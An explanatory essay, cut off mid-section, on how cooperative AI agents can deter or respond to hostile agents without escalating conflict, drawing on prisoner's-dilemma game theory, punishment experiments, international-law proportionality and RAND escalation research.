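# Whether cooperative AI systems can defend themselves against hostile ones without escalating conflict

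## What does it mean for an AI system to defend itself without escalating?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It books, buys, schedules, writes code or manages machines for its owner. As companies use more of these agents, agents with different owners interact, and their owners' interests partly conflict. One problem is getting these agents to cooperate. Another is how a cooperative agent should respond when another agent does harm, so that it protects its owner without starting a lasting conflict.

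Suppose a weather-forecasting firm and a film studio rent time on the same computing cluster. Each has an AI agent that manages its jobs, and the agents routinely lend each other idle machines. One night the studio's agent cancels a forecasting job to free machines for its own work, and eight hours of results are lost. The forecaster's agent finds the results missing in the morning.

It has five broad options. It can accept the loss and run the job again. It can block, by changing the permissions on its jobs so that no outside agent can cancel them. It can withdraw cooperation and stop lending machines. It can retaliate by canceling one of the studio's jobs. Or it can call in a third party, the operator of the cluster, who has the logs and the authority to restrict an account.

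All of these responses can go wrong. If the forecaster's agent absorbs the loss, the studio's agent has found a way to get machines without consequences and may well use it again. A block prevents the next cancellation but does nothing about last night's, and it may shut out agents that had a good reason for access. If the forecaster's agent withdraws cooperation, both firms lose the use of idle machines. The operator may be slow to respond. Striking back carries a particular danger because the cancellation may have come from a bug, or from a clean-up rule that treats any quiet job as dead. The studio's agent would then have no record of having done anything wrong, so it would treat the retaliation as the first attack and, if its policy is to answer attacks, retaliate in turn.

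In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a University College London thesis, Baumann (2022) writes that an agent facing others with hostile or belligerent tendencies should resist exploitation while avoiding an escalating conflict. Exploitation here means repeatedly gaining from another agent's cooperation without returning it. Escalation means an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one party regards as significant. Baumann adds that punishment for defection, "actual or perceived", should be proportionate. His example of excessive punishment is the "grim trigger", a rule under which a single defection ends cooperation for good. He does not specify whether punishment should be proportionate to the harm suffered or to what it takes to stop that harm.

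An agent can avoid escalation by absorbing every loss, or discourage attacks by answering every injury with all the force it has. It is harder to find one policy that both discourages attacks and avoids escalation when the agent can only guess at its opponent's motives. Baumann concedes that no policy can reach a cooperative outcome against an opponent that defects regardless of what anyone does. The most an agent can do against such an opponent is keep its losses small.

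The problem belongs to the field of cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It distinguishes this "horizontal" problem, among several parties whose preferences all count, from the "vertical" problem of alignment, which is making an AI system do what its owner intends. Alignment alone does not ensure cooperation, since both agents on the cluster may be doing exactly what their owners asked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about agents whose owners have diverging interests, and treats conflict as one of the main ways multi-agent systems fail.

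We should not expect smarter agents to stop fighting on their own. Baumann lists reasons why capable agents still end up in conflict, including promises that nobody can believe, incompatible commitments, different ideas of fairness, false beliefs about the other side, and malevolence. An example from Dafoe and colleagues shows how defence can leave everyone worse off when promises aren't credible. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane. She would gladly let the drivers behind her pass, but one of them might take the space and none can credibly promise not to, so she stays put and everyone waits.

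### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study exploitation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means gaining at the other player's expense. The usual scores are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
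|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T = 5 (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). If both cooperate, each gets R = 3 (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P = 1 (the punishment).

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Baumann calls the first difference (T − R, here 2) greed and the second (P − S, here 1) fear. The studio's agent might cancel forecasting jobs out of greed, because it can use the machines, or out of fear, because it expects the forecaster's agent to cancel its jobs first. An observer would see the same move in both cases. If both players defect, they get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The game also requires that 2R exceed T +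 S (6 against 5), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

In a single round, a player has no reason not to defect. Repetition can provide one, because defecting in one round can affect how the other player behaves in later rounds. But the end of the game must be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

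The discount factor is the weight a player gives to future rounds. It is a number between 0 and 1, commonly written δ (machine-learning papers tend to use γ). A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and x points in every round are worth x/(1 − δ) in total. δ can represent a player's patience or the chance that another round will happen. At δ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 to each player. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a partner that always defects, while the partner gets 50. The partner gains 20 more than it would from mutual cooperation, so an agent that never responds to defection gives its partner a standing reason to exploit it. But a permanent feud, in which both sides always defect, is worth only 10 to each, a third of what they would get by cooperating.

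The same payoffs show why avoiding conflict cannot be the only measure of success. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection is conflict by this test because both players could have had 3, but one-sided exploitation is not, because every alternative gives the exploiter less than 5. An agent that always let others exploit it would therefore avoid conflict under this definition.

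Similarly, retaliation raises the players' combined score only if it restores cooperation for long enough to make up the points lost in the meantime. The two players together get 6 points per round from mutual cooperation, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 from mutual defection. A victim that starts to defect in return raises its own score from 0 to 1 but cuts the total from 5 to 2. If one round of this brings the exploiter back to cooperation, the total rises to 6, and the pair recovers the 3 lost points after three rounds of cooperation (ignoring discounting). If the exploiter keeps defecting, the pair never recovers them. There may still be good reasons to resist in that case, such as fairness to the victim.

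The prisoner's dilemma greatly simplifies real dealings between agents. Baumann points out that outside toy games it is often unclear which move is cooperative, and that a division one agent regards as fair can look like exploitation to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also warns that prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models are weak evidence about agents in real use. The models' choices are affected by how the story is framed, the game has probably appeared in their training data, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The foundation would prefer researchers to examine agents' properties one at a time, and a few of these properties matter a good deal for self-defence.

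### Cooperative, hostile and coherent agents

As a working definition, a cooperative agent seeks outcomes good for all parties and gives some weight to others' interests, so long as the others do not exploit it. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes a formal definition as still a matter of research. It also gives a practical reason for the condition about exploitation. Most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first, and an agent too generous for anyone to deploy will not improve many outcomes.

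In Baumann's model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other player's, where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how cooperative the agent is. If α is 1 and the other player always defects, the agent values cooperating at 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates in every round, scoring 0 each time while the other player scores 5. With these payoffs, the same happens at any α above one quarter. An agent that judges each round this way needs some means of lowering α when the other player takes without giving. Baumann proposes adjusting α according to an estimate of the other player's cooperativeness.

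A hostile agent knowingly harms or exploits another, whether for gain or for the harm itself. The word "knowingly" excludes an agent with a bug, although the victim may not be able to tell the difference. The choice of defence depends on the motive. An agent that exploits for gain has no reason to continue once it no longer gains. Spite is harder to deal with. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists it under "positional preferences", which lead an agent to count another's benefit as bad in itself. If α, the weight an agent gives to the other's payoff, is −1, which is outside the range Baumann considers, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to the spiteful agent and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so it loses nothing when cooperation breaks down. Withdrawing cooperation will cut short its exploitation of a partner, but the prospect of losing that cooperation gives it no reason to refrain,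 however much it values the future.

A coherent agent follows a single stable policy across time, situations and copies of itself. The definition includes copies because, unlike a person or a state, a trained model can run as millions of separate instances, and an attacker may meet any of them.

Coherence matters for deterrence because retaliating after an attack usually looks pointless, since it would leave the agent worse off without undoing the harm. An agent that weighs each case afresh will often let the matter drop, and an attacker who knows this has little to fear. Hammond and colleagues mention the human parallel of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice lives in the case at hand but save more over the years through its reputation. The agent benefits from the policy as a whole, and only if others expect it to stick to that policy.

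Inconsistency among copies weakens a threat in the same way. In the game above, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points in that round. If every copy of the victim responds with a 4-point penalty, the attacker loses 2 points overall. If only two copies in five do so, the expected penalty is 1.6 points, and the attacker still gains 0.4 points on average. Promises need the same reliability, because an offer to resume cooperation gives an attacker a reason to stop only if it believes that whichever copy it meets next will honour the offer.

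A coherent agent is not necessarily peaceful. An agent that always exploits everyone it meets is coherent. So is an agent that repays each injury with one twice as large, and if two of those meet, the tenth blow is 512 times the size of the first. Responding reliably is also dangerous when the alarm is false. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimeter system, known as "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the leadership. It was credible because it was automatic and largely irrevocable, which also meant there would have been little chance to stop it once something set it off. They also describe how an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

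Whether coherence helps therefore depends on the policy the agent follows, how well it can tell an attack from an accident, and how it defends itself. An agent can discourage attacks in two ways. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens to retaliate, as when the forecaster's agent announces that it will cancel one studio job for every job it loses. In deterrence by denial, it makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when the forecaster's agent locks its jobs so that the studio's agent has nothing to gain from attacking.

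## When does retaliation deter a hostile agent?

Punishment deters an opponent when it expects to lose more later than it gains by defecting now. The easiest case to calculate is the grim trigger, Baumann's example of excessive punishment, under which a single defection ends cooperation for good. No withdrawal of cooperation lasts longer, so if the grim trigger fails to deter an opponent, a milder withdrawal will fail too.

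Suppose two players both follow this rule and one of them considers defecting. If it keeps cooperating, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it defects, it gets T once and then P in every later round, because the other player stops cooperating and its own best reply is to defect as well. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

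which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Compared with cooperating, a player that defects gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.9, defecting yields 5 + 9 = 14, while cooperating yields 30. At δ = 0.5, both yield 6. At δ = 0.3, defecting yields about 5.4 and cooperating about 4.3, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter even an opponent that fully believes it.

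The folk theorem extends this result beyond steady cooperation. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) states the theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the standard game, a player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, meets the condition. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which gives it only 1 per round. The same threat can therefore sustain either a fair deal or a lopsided one, and the theorem doesn't predict which the players will end up with.

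Retaliation deters a hostile agent only by reducing its payoff in later rounds. This works only if the agent observes the response, connects it to its own act, values the future and can change course. If the studio's agent never checks how many machines the forecaster lends, it won't notice when the lending stops. Even if it notices, it may blame the shortage on a busy night. Next month's loans will matter little to it if the studio plans to shut it down when the film is finished. A script that cancels every quiet job will keep doing so however others respond.

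The more patient the opponent is, the less reliably its defections need to be detected to deter it. Suppose it believes that a defection will set off the grim trigger with probability q and otherwise go unpunished. Defecting gains it 2 points but loses it an average of q × 2δ/(1 − δ) points. At δ = 0.9, the full penalty is 18 points, so deterrence requires q to be at least one-ninth. At δ = 0.6, the full penalty is only 3 points, so q must be at least two-thirds.

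The opponent also has to know about the threat before it acts. Grim trigger, which responds to a single defection by defecting forever, can't teach an opponent to cooperate, because an opponent that has set it off can't win cooperation back by behaving better. An agent that learns by trial and error will learn to cooperate only if the retaliation stops when it stops defecting.

### Five kinds of harmful opponent

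The inequality above applies directly to a self-interested opponent, which does harm because it gains by it. If the studio's agent is patient and finds that each cancellation loses it loans worth more than the machines, it will stop. Retaliation is less effective against an opponent that defects out of fear, because a threat to hit back doesn't reassure it that the victim won't strike first. Such an opponent also needs a believable promise of cooperation.

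A mistaken opponent doesn't know that it is doing harm, so threats can't deter it. The studio's agent was in this position if a faulty clean-up rule caused the cancellation. Retaliation might alert it to the problem, but a message would do so with far less damage. The grim trigger does badly here because one accident ends cooperation permanently. If an accident happens in one round out of 20, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average. Making the studio pay for its mistakes would give it a reason to test its clean-up rule, but a bill would do that without ending the relationship.

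Some agents do harm because their instructions conflict. The studio may have told its agent to respect other users' jobs and also to finish rendering by six in the morning no matter what. Retaliation doesn't change these instructions, and it may make things worse, because an agent that loses borrowed machines an hour before its deadline has more reason to take someone else's. Only the person who wrote the instructions can resolve the conflict, so pressure works only if it reaches that person.

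An opponent may also be unable to adapt. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) models a meeting between a player that always defects and one that cooperates until the other defects, so the cooperator helps only in the first round. In the standard game at δ = 0.9, the cooperator's total is 9, compared with 0 if it had cooperated in every round, and the defector's total falls from 50 to 14. Withdrawing cooperation limits the cooperator's losses but doesn't deter the defector, which still defects in every round.

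Retaliation may still affect whoever chose the exploiter, however. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's model, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, and strategies that score well spread through the population. If the chance of another round is greater than c/b, a lone defector among players who retaliate by withdrawing cooperation scores less than they do, and its strategy dies out. (The grim-trigger formula gives the same threshold for these payoffs.) An owner may likewise replace an agent that earns little because nobody will deal with it.

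The more spiteful an agent is, the harder it is to deter. If an agent subtracts half of the other player's payoff from its own, then α, the weight it gives to the other's payoff, is −0.5. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 to this agent, mutual cooperation 1.5 and mutual defection 0.5. The minimum discount factor at which the grim trigger deters it rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. At α = −1, the agent values mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation. The threshold is then 1, so the grim trigger cannot deter such an agent if it discounts the future at all.

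A victim could in principle deter even this agent by giving up some of its own points to inflict harm. Suppose the victim can give up 1 point to make the attacker lose 4. The attacker subtracts the victim's loss from its own and counts a net loss of 3. But if the attacker has the same weapon, it counts a net gain of 3 each time it uses it unprovoked, and it counts no loss from a fight that hurts both sides equally. Threatening such an agent with a fight is therefore a poor plan. Making its attacks fail is better because that works whatever the attacker wants.

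### Threats that are costly to carry out

Even a self-interested opponent will ignore a threat if it expects the victim to back down. Game theorists test whether a threat is credible with a condition called subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if neither player could gain by departing from its strategy at any point the game might reach, including points reached only after a player has broken an agreement.

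*Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out the standard example of a threat that fails the test, in which a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of 20 markets and can either fight an entrant or share the market with it. If the store would always fight, the competitors stay out and the threat costs it nothing. But if a competitor did enter the last market, the store would do better to share, because it would have no later market to protect. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last market wouldn't deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning rules out the threat in every earlier market, just as it rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

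The grim trigger passes this test when the game has no known last round. Once each player expects the other to defect, defecting gets 1 and cooperating gets 0, so neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. But both would gain by returning to it together. At δ = 0.9, mutual defection is worth 10 to each of them from that point on, and mutual cooperation is worth 30. The studio's agent only has to send a message proposing that they both start cooperating again. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can talk to each other will accept such a proposal. An opponent that expects this to happen has little to fear from the punishment.

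Farrell and Maskin therefore look for agreements that both sides would still want to keep after a defection. They call an agreement "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it can never lead to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation it could lead to. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the feud. In their solution for the prisoner's dilemma, the offender cooperates for a while as the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. On the cluster, the studio's agent might lend machines for a few nights without borrowing any.

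One round of this is enough in the standard game at δ = 0.9:

- The victim gets 5 and then a return to cooperation, worth 32 in all. Cancelling the punishment would give it 30, so it has no wish to cancel.
- The offender gets 0 and then cooperation, worth 27. If it refuses and defects, it gets 1 and the punishment starts again, which is worth 25.3. It does better to accept.
- A player thinking about defecting in the first place can expect 5 now and the punishment next, worth 29.3, against 30 for continuing to cooperate.

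The margin in the last comparison is small, but a second round of punishment cuts the value of defecting to about 26.9. This milder rule requires more patient players than the grim trigger, because a single round of punishment deters only if δ is at least two-thirds, while the grim trigger deters if δ is at least one half.

Not every game allows such a punishment. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete on price, an agreement to share the full monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets more than about 32% of it. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, the players can't sustain anything better than the outcome of a single round. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found an incorrect step in the proof of the general conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly more demanding (*A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, 2019). The arithmetic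 for the prisoner's dilemma above doesn't rely on the general proof.

An agent could also commit in advance to never pardoning a defection. This would restore the grim trigger's deterrent effect, but a false alarm would again end cooperation permanently.

### Withdrawing cooperation and paying to do harm

A victim that withdraws cooperation stops giving its opponent a benefit. It can go further and use up its own resources to make the opponent worse off, which economists call costly punishment. The forecaster's agent would do this if it used its computing budget to flood the studio's queue with junk jobs.

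Withdrawing cooperation is a more credible threat than costly punishment. Against a steady defector in the standard game, withdrawing cooperation immediately raises the victim's score from 0 to 1 per round, so the opponent has good reason to expect it. Costly punishment lowers the victim's score and makes sense only if it changes what somebody does later. According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proof of the folk theorem relies on punishments that are rational for the victim only because the original offender would otherwise punish the victim.

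In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested costly punishment on 104 students from the Boston area. The students played anonymously in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. When an interaction ended, the computer matched them with new partners. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting gained 1 unit and cost the partner 1. Half of the sessions added a third option of paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. The researchers chose that ratio because earlier work had found it more effective than others at promoting cooperation.

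| Partner's benefit from cooperation | Costly punishment available? | Choices to cooperate | Choices to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | No | 21.2% | n/a |
| 2 units | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | No | 43.0% | n/a |
| 3 units | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in these games if the chance of another round is at least about 0.67 in one and 0.5 in the other. The actual chance was 0.75, so cooperation was sustainable in theory in all four sessions, yet in one of them nearly four choices in five were defections. Adding costly punishment made cooperation much more common but did not significantly change average earnings, because the losses to punishers and the players they punished offset the gains.

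The players who punished most earned least. In the version of the game with the smaller benefit, none of the five top earners ever used costly punishment. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the winners had simply met nicer partners. They found instead that high earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting in return, while low earners tended to punish. Punishers and non-punishers cooperated about equally often, so exploiting others doesn't explain the winners' higher earnings.

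One of the recorded games shows how punishing could go wrong. A player cooperated in the first round, but the partner defected. The player punished in each of the next four rounds, and the partner kept defecting. The player finished with −10 units and the partner with −9, when five rounds of mutual cooperation would have given them 5 each.

These results are stronger evidence against using costly punishment than against having it available. In the version with the smaller benefit, the option more than doubled cooperation, and unprovoked defection grew over the session only when the students had no way to punish. In the version with the larger benefit, unprovoked defection fell over the session even without punishment. So some of the winners, at least in the version with the smaller benefit, may have profited from a fear of punishment that other players paid to create. The study can't settle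 this, because it compares people who chose to punish with people who chose not to. It does show that a player who can already defect in return gains little from also using costly punishment.

Costly punishment doesn't seem to promote cooperation between two players, even when one is more powerful than the other. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them more likely to switch, and in some conditions it made them more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate.

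Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2009), in *Direct Reciprocity with Costly Punishment*, reached a similar result with a model. They simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, allowing every strategy that chooses among cooperating, defecting and punishing based on the other player's last move. The most successful strategy was generous tit for tat, which returns cooperation, usually answers defection with defection, sometimes forgives, and never uses costly punishment. The usual reply to defection was still to defect when the payoff a player gave up to punish ranged from a tenth to ten times what it gave up to cooperate.

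Defecting in return denies the offender what it wanted and spares the victim the loss it would take by cooperating. Costly punishment makes the offender lose more, but the victim also takes a loss and can't make another move that round. Generosity helps because it lets two cooperative players recover after a mistake. The model leaves out reputation, because each player reacts only to what its current partner did to it.

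In *When Punishment Pays*, Roberts (2013) replies that punishment can serve the punisher's own interest in groups. Withdrawing cooperation from a group also harms its innocent members, while a fine harms only the defector. In his example, three players make contributions that are doubled and shared equally, so contributing 1 unit costs the giver a net third of a unit and gives each of the others two-thirds. If a punisher pays 1 unit to fine a defector 3, and the defector makes up for it by contributing more in later rounds, the punisher eventually gets back 6 units.

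That return depends on defectors responding to a fine by cooperating, and on enough rounds remaining for them to do so. By similar reasoning, punishment should have been profitable in Dreber and colleagues' game too. Players gave up 2 units by switching from defection to cooperation, so losing 4 to punishment should have been a strong reason to switch. But punishment typically failed to restore cooperation, and some players punished back. The disagreement is therefore largely about how targets behave, and a victim can't count on Roberts's return until it has seen how its opponent reacts.

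Punishment can also be worthwhile if it builds a reputation that deters observers, even if the target never changes. In the model in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, potential attackers can give up some of their payoff to find out whether a player has retaliated recently, and retaliation can then deter enough attacks to be worthwhile. The benefit may be modest. In *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) found that when reputations matter, punishing is efficient only in a narrow range of conditions. Observers can also learn from a withdrawal of cooperation. If the cluster's other users can see that the forecaster's agent stops lending to anyone who cancels its jobs, the forecaster may get much of the same protection without using resources to harm anyone.

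## How does a proportionate response differ from escalation?

Baumann advises agents to keep punishment proportionate but doesn't say what it should be proportionate to. International lawyers have long argued about this, because states often have to respond to each other's wrongs without a higher authority to step in. They limit a response either by the injury the victim has suffered or by what the victim must do to stop the attack. Although these rules bind only states, a designer could build either limit into an agent's policy.

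### Two measures of proportion

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step, such as suspending another country's treaty rights, that a state takes to make a wrongdoer meet its obligations. *Article 51. Proportionality* requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the wrong was and which rights were at stake. It is one of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. (The UN Charter has a different Article 51, on self-defence.)

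The two sides' losses don't have to be equal. The Commission cites a dispute in which France refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which cost the French side more. The arbitrators accepted this because the United States also had a point of principle to protect, though they admitted they could judge only very approximately. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had no justification for abandoning a joint project, but that Czechoslovakia went too far when it diverted the river, because this deprived Hungary of its fair share of a resource that belonged to both.

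In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980), the speaker, evidently Roberto Ago, who had drafted the article under discussion, argued that self-defence should be judged by whether it serves to repel the attack, rather than by comparing the defender's action with the attacker's. He said a state under attack should not have to accept a limit that would make its defence fail. He still wanted the response to be reasonable, since a minor armed attack does not excuse a full act of aggression in return. In *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013), Kretzmer writes that both tests compete within the law of self-defence. He thinks the test based on the aim of the response fits better, but finds no agreement on which aims are legitimate.

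The two measures can conflict. Suppose the studio's agent cancels a forecasting job that has run for ten minutes, and then cancels another every hour. The forecaster's agent can't lock its jobs, so it can stop the cancellations only by closing the link between the two firms' machines, which will make the studio lose 100 machine-hours of rendering. The injury measure rules this out because the harm is far out of proportion to a few ten-minute losses, but the self-defence measure allows it because nothing milder would work.

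Suppose a lock becomes available that would not harm the studio. The self-defence measure then allows only the lock. The injury measure would still allow a small penalty if its purpose was to make the studio comply. The Commission's articles do not allow countermeasures as punishment. They also require a countermeasure to stay commensurate with the injury, even when only a larger one would secure compliance.

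The self-defence measure gives an agent a stopping point, because once the attack is over and the jobs are safe, there is nothing left to repel. But an agent that overestimates the threat, for example by expecting endless attacks, can use this measure to justify almost any response as necessary. The injury measure leaves less room for this error, since the agent can check its response against a loss that has already happened.

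### When a response counts as escalation

A proportionate response can still escalate a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as a rise in intensity or scope that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. Proportionality is judged by comparing amounts, such as hours lost on each side, so a response can be proportionate even if a participant thinks it has changed the kind of conflict they are in.

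Thresholds can be borders, types of target or types of weapon. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy in the 1960s, described limited war as tacit bargaining, in which enemies who hardly talk can still settle on limits if those limits are conspicuous enough. A ban on using any nuclear weapons, for example, is easier to keep to than a limit on how many can be used. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, arranged levels of conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, more than half of which involved nuclear weapons.

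The RAND researchers find the ladder metaphor misleading for two reasons. The rungs have no agreed order, since nobody can say in advance whether an enemy will be angrier about an attempt to kill its leader or a grave insult to its religion. Climbing a ladder is also deliberate, whereas countries often escalate without meaning to. They prefer to picture escalation as a climber crossing a steep slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

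Sometimes neither side sees a matching response as escalation. When Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, the Allies followed with gas attacks, and neither side regarded this as a significant further step. But a matching response can still be seen as escalation. North Vietnamese forces made extensive use of Laos and Cambodia before American forces launched major operations there, yet many observers, including Americans, saw the American operations as a significant escalation.

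A threshold may also be visible to only one side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. NATO had been bombing for some time, but it had not used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Better intelligence would not always prevent this kind of surprise because, as RAND researchers point out, leaders often don't know how they will react to an act until it happens.

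The same can happen on the cluster. The studio's agent canceled a job on machines that the two firms share, and the forecaster's agent lost eight hours of results. The forecaster's agent responds by canceling a rendering job that has also run for eight hours, but on a machine that the studio reserves for itself. The forecaster's agent sees an equal exchange, while the studio's agent sees the first break-in to its private machines. A response of the same kind, in the same place, is less likely to cross a boundary that the other side cares about.

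How to prevent escalation depends on its cause. If an opponent escalates deliberately because it expects to gain, the RAND researchers recommend deterrence, preferably with a visible ability to make the attack fail. An opponent that does not know it is crossing a line needs to be told where the line is. Preventing accidental escalation requires better control over one's own forces. In August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and this contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

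These remedies can work against each other. A force on alert to deter an attack is more likely to cause an accident, and reassurance meant for a nervous opponent may encourage an aggressive one. Publishing a threshold can also encourage opponents to act just below it. According to a later RAND report, Russia, China and Iran have exploited the United States' thresholds for major war in this way. An agent that announces "I will respond to any loss above one machine-hour" should likewise expect some losses just below that. It can reduce this problem by also adding up small losses, so that repeated ones eventually cross the threshold.

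### Why equal responses can grow

Two sides may agree on every threshold and still escalate because they measure harm differently. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) showed this in an experiment on six pairs of people. Each person rested a left index finger in a support, under a force sensor. A motor started the exchange by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The researchers told each person to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

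The force rose by an average of 38% on each turn, even though participants had been told to keep it equal and had no reason to try to win. Over eight turns it increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its starting level, and the rise was significant in every pair.

A second experiment looked for the cause, testing 12 other people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they tried to reproduce the force. They pushed too hard when they pressed directly with their right finger, but came much closer to the right force when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and partly cancels the sensation, so that people feel a force they produce themselves at about half strength. Each player therefore had to press harder than the other had to feel that they had pressed equally.

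Software has no sense of touch, so this error won't carry over to AI agents. But an agent could easily end up with a similar bias, because it has much better information about its own losses than about the other side's. The forecaster's agent has a record that the canceled job delayed a forecast, that the delay upset a customer, and that the rerun used up machines it had promised elsewhere. When it cancels one of the studio's rendering jobs, it can detect only that the job has ended. If it sizes its response by counting the harm it has recorded on each side, it will retaliate too heavily against the studio, and the studio's agent will do the same in return.

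A simple model shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, not a description of any real agent. Suppose each side perceives p times the harm that the other actually did and returns a fraction r of what it perceives. If one blow does harm h, the next does r × p × h, and after n exchanges the harm per blow is

h × (r × p)ⁿ.

The harm grows when r × p is greater than 1 and shrinks when it is less than 1. Suppose each side overestimates harm by 20%, so p = 1.2. If both try to return exactly what they received (r = 1), ten exchanges multiply the harm by about 6.2. If both return only 80% of what they perceive (r = 0.8), r × p is 0.96, and the harm falls to about two-thirds of its original level after ten exchanges. At the 38% rise per turn in the finger experiment, ten exchanges would multiply the harm by about 25.

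A feud can still do a lot of damage when r × p is just below 1, because the blows fade slowly. At 0.96, they eventually add up to 25 times the first blow. If both sides return half of what they perceive, r × p is 0.6 and the total is only 2.5 times the first blow.

One restrained agent can also end the feud without the other's agreement. Suppose the studio's agent returns all the harm it perceives, and both agents still overestimate harm by 20%. If the forecaster's agent returns a fraction r of the harm it perceives, each of its responses will be 1.44r times as large as its last. The feud dies down if r is less than about 0.69. To choose a low enough r, the forecaster's agent needs a fair idea of how large the errors are, but it doesn't need to know which side started the feud.

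The model leaves out that real agents can misread an accident as an attack, reach a limit on the harm they can do, or switch to a new kind of attack when the other side crosses a threshold. It also assumes that each side only responds to the other, but a hostile agent may attack again whatever the victim does. A victim that discounts its responses may then make attacks more worthwhile.

### Telling a spiral from an attack

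Restraint helps if the other side is only responding, but it may hurt if the other side is looking for a weak target. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described these two possibilities as the spiral model and the deterrence model of conflict between states. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack and responds with more precautions, which confirm the other's fears. Reassurance helps in this situation, and threats make it worse. In the deterrence model, one side wants to gain at the other's expense and treats concessions as a sign of weakness, so firmness helps and reassurance makes things worse.

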